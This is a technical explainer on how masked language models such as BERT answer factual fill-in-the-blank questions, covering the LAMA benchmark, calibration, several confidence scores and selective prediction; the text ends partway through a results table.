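# Uncertainty and factual correctness in masked language models, and the effect of prompt wording

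## How a masked language model answers a factual question

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of them. The best-known one is BERT, which Google released in 2018. The hidden word can be anywhere in a sentence, including where it completes a factual statement. Given "The capital of France is [MASK]", BERT returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and its answer is correct if "Paris" gets the highest. Researchers call such a sentence a cloze question, after a fill-in-the-blank test from 1953.

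If those probabilities showed how far to trust an answer, a user could accept one whose top word gets 0.95 and look up one whose top word gets 0.1. Whether they do is an empirical question without a simple answer. The probability does not measure truth, and it can change when someone rewords the sentence without changing its meaning. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2019 to 2024 and concerns BERT and its close relatives, which are much smaller than current systems.

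Masked models are still heavily used in 2026, though rarely to answer questions. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists their main uses as finding documents for a larger model to draw on, filtering the text that trains such models, and scoring outputs in reinforcement learning. A matched comparison cited in *NeoMME* (2026) found them better at classification and retrieval but worse at generation than causal language models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. A filter discards documents that score below a chosen threshold, so whoever sets the threshold needs to know what the score means. However, systems built for these uses usually give the model a new output layer, so findings about how it fills in blanks apply to them only in part. The findings apply more directly to masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in a fully masked sequence over several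 steps. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) explains that the component that fills in those blanks learns from much the same objective as BERT.

### From the sentence to a probability

To complete "Dante was born in [MASK]", BERT first splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 30,000 entries. BERT keeps common words whole but splits rare names into several tokens. The software adds a marker at the start and a separator at the end. The blank is a special token that stands for no word.

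The model then turns each token into a vector, a row of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In BERT-large, the larger of the two original versions, 24 layers update these vectors in turn, and in each layer every position can use information from all the others, on both sides. The output at the masked position therefore depends on "Dante" and "born", and would also depend on any tokens after the blank.

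Call that final vector h. For each vocabulary word w, the output layer computes a raw score, or logit:

z(w) = u(w) · h + b(w)

Here u(w) and b(w) are numbers that the model learned for that word. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every word v in the vocabulary

The exponential makes each value positive, and the division makes them all add up to one. If the probability of "Italy" rises, the total probability of the other words must therefore fall, and "Florence" may be among the words that become less probable. The word with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

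A model's top candidates can have nearly equal probabilities. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked BERT-large where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born. Read as natural logarithms, the reported log probabilities give about 0.17 each for Rome and Florence, 0.15 for Naples, 0.09 for Milan and 0.08 for Bologna. Conti was born in Florence, but Rome's probability was slightly higher, so the answer counts as wrong.

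### The LAMA benchmark

That example comes from LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues built at Facebook AI Research and University College London. LAMA treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation the researchers wrote one template, such as "X was born in Y", which they could use for hundreds of people. They replaced X with a subject, masked Y, and checked which word the model ranked first.

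The facts come from four sources. Google-RE supplies about 5,500 facts on birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. T-REx, which links facts from the Wikidata database to Wikipedia text, supplies about 34,000 facts in 41 relations. ConceptNet adds commonsense statements ("Ravens can fly"), and 305 questions come from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, rewritten by hand as sentences with a blank. Later work has mostly used the T-REx facts. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, found 44 datasets for probing models in this way.

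Petroni and colleagues restricted their test in ways that affect later results. They kept only facts whose object is a single token, because filling several blanks at once requires extra settings that would make the measurement less clear. To compare models with different vocabularies, they had each model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all of them shared. When a question had several correct answers in the dataset, they removed all but the one being tested before ranking.

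The main measure is precision at rank 1, the share of facts for which the model ranks the right object first. BERT-large reached 32.3% on T-REx, averaged over relations. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital-of, 34.2% on relations where many subjects share an object, such as birthplace, and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have many objects and an object many subjects. The right object was among the top ten in about 60% of cases.

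Petroni and colleagues regard the 32.3% accuracy as a lower bound, since another template might do better. However, a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the relation's most frequent object scores 22.0% on the same facts. That baseline takes its counts from the test data, but Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, cite a version that takes them from separate data and still scores 17.3%. They also point out that single-token answers are frequent words, such as the names of large countries and famous cities, which are easier to predict than the names of villages. A model could therefore achieve a fair part of this accuracy by learning only what usually follows "was born in".

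### What training makes the probability estimate

BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training software picks 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. It replaces 80% of those with the mask, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged, so that the model does not depend on a symbol that later tasks never contain. At each chosen position, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the original token. This loss is still standard. For example, *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) changes which tokens to hide but keeps the same loss.

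Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The only yardstick is the word that the author wrote.

Suppose that, out of every hundred times writers begin "Dante was born in", they go on with "Florence" 60 times, "Italy" 30 times and "Tuscany" 10 times. A model that gives these words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.30 bits. A bolder model, with 0.9 on "Florence" and 0.05 on each of the others, does better on the 60 occasions and much worse on the remaining 40, and its average is 1.82 bits. No other set of probabilities beats the first one. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, give the general version. Write p for the distribution of words that fill a blank in text and q for the model's distribution. Then

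average loss = entropy of p + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy of p depends only on the text, so training cannot reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. Masked training therefore moves the model's probability for each word towards the frequency with which that word fills the blank.

Nobody can check directly whether a model has learned the true probabilities of words in natural text, because nobody knows those probabilities. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, avoided this problem by deriving a grammar of 2.5 million weighted rules from half a million book sentences and generating 7.5 million new sentences from it, which let them calculate the exact probability of every word at every blank. A small BERT trained on the generated sentences matched those probabilities well. Its log probabilities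 accounted for 92.7% of the variation in the true ones, and the rank correlation was 0.97. The model had only 9.5 million parameters, and the artificial sentences lack some of the cues in real ones, so the result is better evidence that masked language models can learn the true probabilities than of how closely BERT itself matches them.

For most facts, though, the training text contains few mentions from which to learn a frequency. Wikipedia may mention a minor composer's birthplace only once, so the model has to extrapolate from similar sentences, which is presumably why it predicted five Italian cities for Conti. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the resulting errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model with no training beyond that text should be expected to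 get at least 20% of them wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. The paper derives this for models that generate text, but the argument does not rely on next-word prediction.

### Where frequency and truth come apart

The probability beside "Florence" is thus an estimate of how often writers put that word in that place. In the invented Dante example, every completion is true, but a model that has learned the text perfectly still gives its top answer a probability of only 0.6. The entropy of its distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates, is 1.30 bits. The remaining 0.4 is assigned to other true completions, so it does not represent doubt about Dante's birthplace.

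Relations that allow several objects make this worse. In Kalo and Fichtel's example, Barack Obama speaks English and Indonesian, but a test that lists only "English" marks "Indonesian" as an error. For the official language of Mauritius, BERT-large gave English a probability of about 0.55 and French about 0.41, and Mauritius uses both in official business. If someone speaks four languages and the model spreads the probability evenly over them, the entropy is two bits. It is also two bits when a model has narrowed a birthplace down to four cities and has no basis for choosing among them, so the same entropy can reflect either full knowledge or a guess.

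Some candidates answer a different question from the one intended. "Dante was born in" can be completed grammatically with "poverty" or "winter" as well as with a place. When Petroni and colleagues asked BERT-large where *The Sharon Cuneta Show*, a Philippine television programme, was created, its top four answers were Manila, Philippines, February and December, with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.04. The template's "created in" can be followed by either a place or a date. The benchmark accepts only "Philippines", so it counts "Manila" as wrong.

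Spelling and word form split the probability further. Asked what the English bulldog is a subclass of, BERT-large gave "dogs" a probability of about 0.74 and "dog" 0.09. Only "dog" is scored as correct, so this counts as a confident error even though the answer is factually right. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect in the causal models GPT-2 and GPT-3. As the most populous nation in North America, "USA" gets a higher probability than "Canada", but the rare form "U.S. of A." gets a lower one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that when the choice is among listed answers, unlisted strings cannot change the winner if their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the top two. They still lower the winner's probability, which makes it a poor measure of confidence.

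Each mask holds only one token, but many answers are longer. Those in Kalo and Fichtel's dataset, which has no single-token rule, average almost five tokens. Even "New York" needs two masks, and BERT predicts each independently of what fills the other. Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured the effect of this on pairs of adjacent words in news summaries. Multiplying BERT-base's two separate predictions gave a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options per word) of 39.3. A joint distribution built to agree with the model's own single-blank predictions lowered it to 8.4. The survey by Youssef and colleagues describes workarounds, such as filling the blanks from left to right or starting with the most confident one, but each yields a somewhat different probability for the same name.

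All of these cases make a model look less sure, or less right, than it should, whereas common falsehoods can make it confident in a wrong answer. In the sentence "Humans use only [MASK] percent of their brains", writers nearly always put "ten", even when they go on to debunk the claim, so a model achieves the lowest loss by giving "ten" a very high probability. The entropy is low and the answer is false, even though the training worked as intended. Kalai and colleagues note that models copy errors from their training text, and that later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. BERT, as LAMA tests it, has had no such later training.

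Studies of much larger causal models report both patterns. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six uncertainty measures on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Errors became clearly more frequent as uncertainty rose on questions with one plausible answer, but the error rate hardly changed on ambiguous questions, such as which rock is most common in Earth's crust (granite on the continents, mafic rock under the oceans). *MAQA* (2024) similarly found that uncertainty predicted errors less well on world-knowledge questions with several answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes a confident error, in which a model misread the word "bug" in a software context with low entropy.

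*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) treats uncertainty and correctness as largely independent when a model recalls trivia. This is hard to reconcile with what Staliūnaitė and colleagues found on single-answer questions, especially since both papers used TriviaQA.

### Ranking ability and calibration

A model's probabilities can track correctness in two ways. Ranking ability is how well they place right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely they match accuracy. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

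A score can have either property without the other. BERT-large gave the four answers below in Petroni and colleagues' examples, but the two scores are invented.

| Cloze question | Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolphe Adam died in … | Paris | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| The native language of Mammootty is … | Malayalam | yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Paul Toungui is a … by profession | lawyer | no | 0.96 | 0.50 |
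| JDK is developed by … | IBM | no | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Score A ranks the answers perfectly, since a cutoff of 0.97 separates the right ones from the wrong ones. But as a set of probabilities it is badly overconfident, averaging 0.97 when only half the answers are right. Score B is perfectly calibrated on these four answers, since half of those at 0.50 are right, but it doesn't help in deciding which ones to look up.

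Someone who can check a tenth of the answers needs only the ranking, but someone weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the effort of checking needs scores that match the probability of being correct. Score A's fault is also easier to correct. Given enough similar answers already marked right or wrong, one can map its scores onto lower ones and keep their order, whereas no mapping can rank four answers that all have the same score.

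Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards a limited form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues give a simple argument for this. If the strings to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability have a higher total probability under the model than their actual share of the text, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss. A model whose training has settled at a minimum should therefore not show this fault. The argument covers a single threshold, so it establishes less than full calibration, and it guarantees agreement only with the text.

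The model's probability for an answer can still be lower or higher than the rate at which that answer is correct. The model is underconfident when it gives "Florence" a probability of 0.6, because that answer is right every time. It is overconfident when it gives "ten percent" a probability near one, because that answer is always wrong. On a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question, the model could appear well calibrated because these errors cancel.

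## Scores for how sure the model is

For each blank, BERT outputs a list of about 30,000 probabilities. Sorting answers by how far to trust them requires a single number for each answer, and there are many ways to get that number from the list. *Selective-LAMA* (Yoshikawa and Okazaki, 2023) compared seven such scores on the LAMA questions, using BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT trained on about nine times as much text. None of the seven needs labelled answers or any source of facts outside the model. They differ a good deal in how much computation they need, and two scores can rank the same two answers differently.

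### Scores from a single prediction

Write w₁ for the word with the highest probability and w₂ for the runner-up. The simplest score is the top probability, usually as a logarithm:

token score = log P(w₁)

The top probability can be read from the same run of the network that produced the answer. Taking its logarithm changes the numbers but not the order of the answers. Masked diffusion models typically fill in the blanks with the highest confidence first, and *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines that confidence as the top probability. The score doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other words.

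The margin compares the top word with the runner-up. Two versions are in use:

log margin = log P(w₁) − log P(w₂)

probability margin = P(w₁) − P(w₂)

Yoshikawa and Okazaki use the log margin, while *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) lists the probability margin as one of two standard scores for masked diffusion models. The two margins can rank the same answers differently. Suppose the top two words have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 for one question, and 0.10 and 0.01 for another. The probability margins are 0.25 and 0.09, so the first answer ranks as surer. The log margin depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 2 for the first question and 10 for the second, so it ranks the second answer as surer. Neither margin uses the probabilities of words below second place.

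Entropy uses the whole list:

H = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v), with the sum running over every candidate v

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when N candidates are equally probable. For BERT's vocabulary, the maximum is about 14.9 bits. Lower entropy means the model is more sure. To compare questions with different numbers of candidates, researchers can divide entropy by its maximum, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Like the margin, entropy needs only one run of the model. Diffusion models also use entropy. One strategy in *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) fills the blank with the lowest entropy first.

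Two invented distributions over five candidates show how much these scores can differ. Distribution A is 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Distribution B is 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005.

| Score | A | B | Surer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| Probability margin | 0.30 | 0.02 | A |
| Log margin (natural) | 0.92 | 0.04 | A |
| Entropy in bits | 1.92 | 1.15 | B |
| Entropy divided by maximum | 0.83 | 0.50 | B |

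In B, the model gives three candidates almost no probability and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two. The first lowers the entropy, and the second shrinks the margin. B is more useful to someone who has time to check two candidates per question, because its top two hold 0.98 of the probability, compared with 0.70 in A. The choice is less clear for someone who must accept or reject the top answer. If the probabilities were accurate, that answer would be right half the time in both cases, and neither margin nor entropy would help predict whether it was right. They can predict correctness better than top probability does only to the extent that the probabilities are wrong.

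Near-ties matter in practice for masked diffusion models. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, argue that top probability is misleading when two candidates are almost equal, and that the margin is then the better guide to which blank to fill next. Choosing the order from the model's own output instead of at random raised the share of Sudoku puzzles solved from under 7% to almost 90%. A Sudoku cell has one right value, which the other cells determine, so the result may not carry over to birthplaces. *DOS* (2026) points out that top probability, margin and entropy are all limited because they are each calculated for one blank at a time.

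Entropy has another weakness when the candidates are the whole vocabulary, because thousands of implausible words can raise it even when the model has a clear favourite. If a model gives its top word a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 29,999 words, the entropy is 1.96 bits, slightly more than that of distribution A, whose top word has a probability of only 0.5.

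Entropy also does not depend on which candidate is true. For the composer Conti's birthplace, BERT-large gave Rome a slightly higher probability than Florence. If the two cities swapped probabilities, the answer would change from wrong to right, but the entropy, top probability and margin would stay the same. Low entropy is evidence for an answer only if a model's narrow distributions tend to peak at true answers, and establishing that requires a set of facts to check against.

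### The choice of candidates

Many tests compare probabilities over a short list of possible answers and rescale them to add up to one:

P(y within list C) = P(y) / Σ P(c), with the sum running over every candidate c in C

Rescaling probabilities over only the candidate answers can turn a small probability into a large one. Suppose a model, asked for a minor painter's birthplace, gives Paris 0.03, Lyon 0.01, Nice 0.005 and Lille 0.005, and spreads the other 0.95 over dates, words such as "poverty" and other places. If the candidates are those four cities, Paris gets 0.60 after rescaling. With the same model, Paris would get 0.91 if the other candidates were three small towns at 0.001 each.

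The log margin between Paris and Lyon stays the same after rescaling because both probabilities are divided by the same number, which cancels out. The probability margin, however, grows from 0.02 to 0.40. Entropy also changes, and dividing it by its maximum only partly corrects the comparison. For example, adding 55 candidates of practically zero probability to distribution A leaves its entropy at 1.92 bits but raises the maximum from 2.32 to 5.91. The ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.33, so the model appears much more certain even though it hasn't changed.

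A list is still useful because it removes completions such as "poverty" and "winter". The rescaled probability then measures how strongly the model would favour each item if the answer had to be on the list, which suits a multiple-choice test. But it can be high even when every item on the list is a poor answer. For example, Paris still gets 0.91 if the painter came from Dijon and Dijon is not on the list.

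*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) is a test built on this principle, with 7,731 questions covering 60 relations. Its answer lists have 5 to 25 options where several subjects can share an answer, and 60 where each answer belongs to a single subject. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) drew shorter lists at random from the lists of 60 and found that average confidence fell as they added options. A confidence of 0.7 on a four-way choice therefore cannot be compared with 0.7 on a sixty-way choice without more information.

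### Scoring the whole sentence

Top probability and the margin, as LAMA-style tests use them, require an answer that fits in one token, which excludes many answers. Wiland and colleagues found that case-sensitive BERT splits the names of 32% of 194 United Nations member states into several tokens ("Togo" becomes "To" and "##go"), while RoBERTa splits 88%. On LAMA's T-REx facts, a single-token rule would discard 63% of the questions for RoBERTa-base, averaged over relations.

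One way round this is to write out a full sentence for each candidate and score the sentence. A causal language model does so naturally, by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. A masked language model has no such chain. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, developed a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. The software hides each token in turn, reads off the log probability of the true token given all the others, and adds up the results:

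PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of W)

Each token needs its own run, so comparing 25 candidates in a ten-token sentence takes about 250 runs, although a computer can do many at once. Salazar and colleagues also trained a version of BERT to estimate the sum in a single run, but its scores were slightly less accurate for choosing among speech transcripts.

The sum differs from the log probability of the sentence, as Salazar and colleagues show with "San Francisco". GPT-2, a causal model, gives the name a log probability of −8.69, of which −7.75 is for "San", a rare first word, and −0.94 is for "Francisco" after "San". RoBERTa-large gives the name a pseudo-log-likelihood of −1.01. Its score for "Francisco" given "San" is close to GPT-2's, but its score for "San" given "Francisco" is almost zero (−0.006). Salazar and colleagues see this as an advantage for measuring fluency, since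 a rare but well-formed name does not lower the score. It is less desirable for comparing candidate answers, because a long name whose parts predict one another gains relative to a short one.

A word can also get too high a score when the model splits it into several tokens. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". Each piece is easy to guess from the other two, so the word gets a high score even if it is surprising in the sentence. They propose hiding the later tokens of the same word along with each token, so that BERT has to predict "so" without seeing "##uven" and "##ir".

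They tested the change on 782 pairs of short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir", in which BERT splits about a fifth of the words. With the original score, longer sentences tended to look more probable than shorter ones. The corrected score reversed this and agreed better with word frequency and with GPT-2. Hiding the whole word every time penalised split words too heavily. The correction made less difference on BLiMP, a test in which a model must give the acceptable sentence of a pair the higher score. It raised BERT-base from 84.2% to 84.7% and RoBERTa-base from 85.4% to 86.7%.

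The correction applies only within a word, though. "San" and "Francisco" are separate words, so each still helps to predict the other, and names such as "Buenos Aires" presumably still get scores that are somewhat too high.

Yoshikawa and Okazaki use the original pseudo-log-likelihood as a confidence score. They put the model's answer into the blank and divide the sum by the number of tokens:

sentence score = PLL(W) / number of tokens in W

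Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long sentence from scoring lower merely because it is long. But the average covers every token, including those in the subject's name and the template. In a ten-token sentence, the log probability of a one-token answer has a weight of only one tenth. If the subject is obscure and their name is hard to predict, the score drops regardless of what the model knows about them.

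### How sentence scores sharpen confidence

Kissling and colleagues apply the softmax function to the scores of all the candidate sentences, which gives each sentence a value between 0 and 1. As the model's confidence, they take either the largest value or the margin between the two largest. Wiland and colleagues give scores for four completions of "The capital of Uganda is": −6.2 for Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The softmax turns these into about 0.65, 0.26, 0.07 and 0.02, so the largest value is 0.65, for Kampala, and the margin is 0.38.

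With a masked model, such a number can differ considerably from the model's probability for the answer given the subject, even if all of its predictions are exact. The following calculation is an illustration of why, and not a published finding. Take a sentence with only two parts, a subject x and an answer y. Its pseudo-log-likelihood is log P(y|x) + log P(x|y), so before normalisation the softmax gives y the weight

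P(y|x) · P(x|y)

Bayes' rule says that P(x|y) = P(y|x) · P(x) / P(y). Since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the confidence in y is proportional to

P(y|x)² / P(y)

The evidence linking subject and answer counts twice, once in each direction. For example, three answers might be equally common overall and have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Counting the evidence twice squares these to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which normalise to confidences of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy drops from 1.30 bits to 0.86, although no information has been added.

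Dividing by P(y) also favours rare answers. If the leading answer here were more than four times as common overall as the runner-up, the runner-up would score higher.

In a closely related result, Torroba Hennigen and Kim proved that multiplying exact single-blank predictions for a pair of words and normalising the product can give a distribution whose own predictions are wrong. Their example has only two words, a and b. The pair "a a" has a probability of 0.97, and each of the other three pairs has 0.01. If the second word is b, the first is equally likely to be a or b, but the multiplied version gives b a probability of 0.98 because b is the rarer word.

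In a test with the real BERT, "man is" was masked in a sentence about a man at a casino. The multiplied version gave the true pair almost no probability, whereas treating the two blanks as independent gave it about 0.2%.

A real factual sentence also contains template words, whose predictability varies with the answer too, so the squaring will not be exact. Kissling and colleagues found masked models more overconfident than causal ones. They suspect the pseudo-log-likelihood is the cause, because masked training never defines a probability for a whole sentence. Double counting could be one way this score causes overconfidence, but no one appears to have measured how much of the overconfidence it explains.

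### Adding or averaging the token scores

Scoring a sentence also requires choosing how to combine its tokens' log probabilities. Kissling and colleagues compared adding and averaging them, over either the whole sentence or only the answer's tokens. They gave accuracy and calibration equal weight, and by that measure adding over the whole sentence worked best for both masked and causal models. Both kinds of averaging brought confidence closer to accuracy, but they reduced accuracy significantly.

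The better match is partly an artefact, because dividing all the scores by the sentence's length shrinks the gaps between them before the softmax. If each of the four sentences about Uganda had eight tokens, averaging would cut the confidence in Kampala from 0.65 to 0.30. For OPT-1.3B, a causal model, averaging over the whole sentence kept every confidence below 0.5. Low confidence matches the low accuracy of a model that is usually wrong. Kissling and colleagues found that averaging made the match worse for accurate models, since confidence stayed low even when the answers were right.

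Averaging lowers accuracy for a different reason, which Wiland and colleagues explain by comparing "souvenir" with the single-token word "gift". Once a model has "so" and "##uven", the final "##ir" is almost certain, so its log probability is close to zero, which raises the word's average. "Souvenir" can therefore have a higher average than "gift" even when it is the less probable word. Kauf and Ivanova's correction does not remove this effect, because the last piece of a word is still easy to predict from the earlier ones.

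Wiland and colleagues also tried scoring only the answer's tokens, which for a one-token answer is the same as LAMA's method of reading the probability at the mask. This needs far fewer runs, but accuracy dropped significantly. A possible reason, given the formula above, is that BEAR uses each answer in a relation equally often, which favors a score that discounts common answers. Such a score might not have this advantage on a collection of facts dominated by a few large countries.

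### Predictions that contradict one another

The two-part calculation assumed that all of the model's predictions were exact, which also makes them consistent. Real masked models do not meet that condition. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) uses a counting argument to show why their predictions can be inconsistent. A language with ten words and two-word sentences has 100 possible sentences, whose probabilities must add up to one, so 99 numbers determine them all. A causal model supplies exactly 99 numbers, nine for the first word and nine for the second word after each of the ten possible first words. A masked model predicts each position from the other, which takes 90 numbers per position, or 180 altogether. Most choices of those 180 numbers do not match any set of sentence probabilities.

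To measure the contradictions, the researchers took pairs of neighbouring words from web text and varied both, as in "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Eight conditional probabilities link these four phrases, and in a consistent model any seven determine the eighth. Across 7,431 such sets, the log of the probability that RoBERTa-base gave differed from the log of the one calculated from the other seven by 0.836, a factor of about 2.3. RoBERTa-large did only slightly better, at 0.792. The researchers concede that their automatic method of building the sets was somewhat unprincipled and that another method could give different figures.

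*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) tested a case closer to a two-word answer. It masked two adjacent words and computed the probability of the true pair in two orders. One order predicts the left word first, then reveals it and predicts the right word. The other starts with the right word. A consistent model gives the pair the same probability in both orders. Every masked model they tested, from the RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and ELECTRA families, gave different probabilities on both encyclopedia and news text, although the differences were smaller for larger models.

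For the masked models, the median difference was close to zero and the spread was wide. Neither order is much better on average, but the choice can matter a lot for a particular name. This fits with Young and colleagues' figures, which use absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

Wagner and colleagues report larger inconsistencies in causal models, which seems to conflict with the counting argument. But they prompted those models to fill in blanks, which requires more predictions than the left-to-right chain provides.

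A multi-word answer therefore has no single probability under a masked model, and any confidence score for it depends partly on the order chosen for the computation. Such choices can also change the answer. Young and colleagues tested UL2-20B, a much larger model trained partly to restore hidden stretches of text, on multiple-choice exam questions. Two ways of masking the same question led to different answers 14% of the time.

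### Scores that test whether an answer holds up

If different computations disagree, their agreement might itself be a sign of knowledge. Yoshikawa and Okazaki's reranking score works on this idea. It takes the 100 most probable words for the blank, scores each again by the length-normalised pseudo-log-likelihood, and records where the original answer now stands:

reranking score = log₂ 100 − log₂ (new rank of w₁)

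An answer that is still first gets 6.64, one that drops to second gets 5.64, and one that drops to last gets 0. The formula comes from research on whether models memorise private information. This score needs the most computation of the seven, about 1,000 model runs for a ten-token sentence. It also ignores the margin between answers, so an answer that narrowly ranks first gets the same 6.64 as one that ranks first by a wide margin. Any flaw in the pseudo-log-likelihood carries over into the new ranking.

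Another of their scores, TemplateDiff, hides the subject and subtracts the probability that the answer then gets from the template alone.

The two remaining scores disturb the model rather than the sentence. They rely on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of values inside the network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Normally the software turns dropout off once training ends. Yoshikawa and Okazaki left it on and ran each question 30 times with different random selections, or dropout masks (which have nothing to do with the mask in the sentence). Write Pₘ for the distribution from run m. The scores are then

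dropout mean = (1/30) Σ Pₘ(w₁)

dropout variance score = −(1/30) Σ (Pₘ(w₁) − dropout mean)²

The mean score is in effect the top probability from an ensemble of 30 slightly different models. Averaging smooths out the quirks of any single model, but mistakes that all 30 share remain. The variance score has a minus sign so that an answer whose probability varies more gets a lower confidence score.

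However, a stable probability is doubtful evidence of knowledge, because a probability near zero can't vary much. Suppose one answer has a probability of about 0.05 that typically varies by 0.01 between runs, and another has a probability of about 0.80 that varies by 0.05. The variances are 0.0001 and 0.0025, so the variance score ranks the first answer as more certain. This may be why the variance score behaved so differently from the others. On questions about birth dates, birthplaces and places of death, top probability was highest for birthplaces, while the variance score showed the opposite trend. The variance score was also by far the worst of the seven at separating right answers from wrong ones.

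## Whether surer answers are more often right

A confidence score is useful if accepting only the high-scoring answers lowers the error rate. Yoshikawa and Okazaki tested their seven scores with selective prediction, which allows the model to decline questions and measures how the error rate changes as it declines more of them.

### How selective prediction works

The model answers every question, and each answer gets a confidence score. The tester picks a threshold, keeps the answers that score at or above it, and replaces the rest with "don't know". The share of questions still answered is the coverage, and the error rate among those answers is the risk. Lowering the threshold until every answer is kept gives a curve of risk against coverage. In an example from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), an image classifier was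 wrong on about 29% of 10,000 pictures, but on only about 6% of the half with the highest confidence scores.

The area under the curve condenses it into one number, and lower is better. For N answers the area is an average of N error rates, a definition that *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still uses:

area = (1/N) Σ R(i), where R(i) is the error rate among the i surest answers

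Take five invented answers, sorted from surest to least sure:

| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last one added is | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Error rate so far | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The average of the bottom row is 0.20. If the third and fourth answers changed places, it would be 0.13, the lowest value possible with two errors in five.

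The area mainly penalizes confident mistakes, because an error near the top of the list counts in every later error rate. Among 1,000 answers, a wrong one in first place adds about 0.0075 to the area, compared with 0.000001 for a wrong one in last place.

It also depends on how often the model is right in the first place, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out in a study of identifying molecules. An area of 0.48 would be poor for an accurate model and excellent for a bad one, so the figure needs two reference points. Write a for the model's accuracy. If the order is random, the error rate is about 1 − a at every threshold, and so is the area. If the order is perfect, all the right answers come first and the error rate is zero up to a coverage of a. At a larger coverage c, the wrong answers make up (c − a)/c of those accepted. Adding this up from a to 1 gives

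perfect area = 1 − a + a ln a

Geifman and colleagues derive the same formula, written in terms of the error rate. The distance between the random and perfect areas is −a ln a, so a score closes this share of the gap:

share closed = (1 − a − area) / (−a ln a)

The share is 0 for a random order, 1 for a perfect order, and negative when the score tends to put wrong answers first.

### The seven scores on the LAMA questions

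Yoshikawa and Okazaki ran BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base on all four LAMA datasets, with the whole vocabulary as candidates. The areas for BERT-base are below. The random row is calculated from the model's accuracy, which was 10.3% on Google-RE, 29.6% on T-REx, 15.8% on ConceptNet and 14.1% on SQuAD.

| Order of answers | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.663 | 0.344 | 0.551 | 0.583 |
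| Top probability | 0.775 | 0.478 | 0.686 | 0.755 |
| Dropout mean | 0.775 | 0.473 | 0.690 | 0.762 |
| Log margin | 0.798 | 0.470 | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| TemplateDiff | 0.778 | 0.472 | 0.782 | – |
| Sentence score | 0.834 | 0.594 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Reranking | 0.835 | 0.597 | 0.834 | 0.798 |
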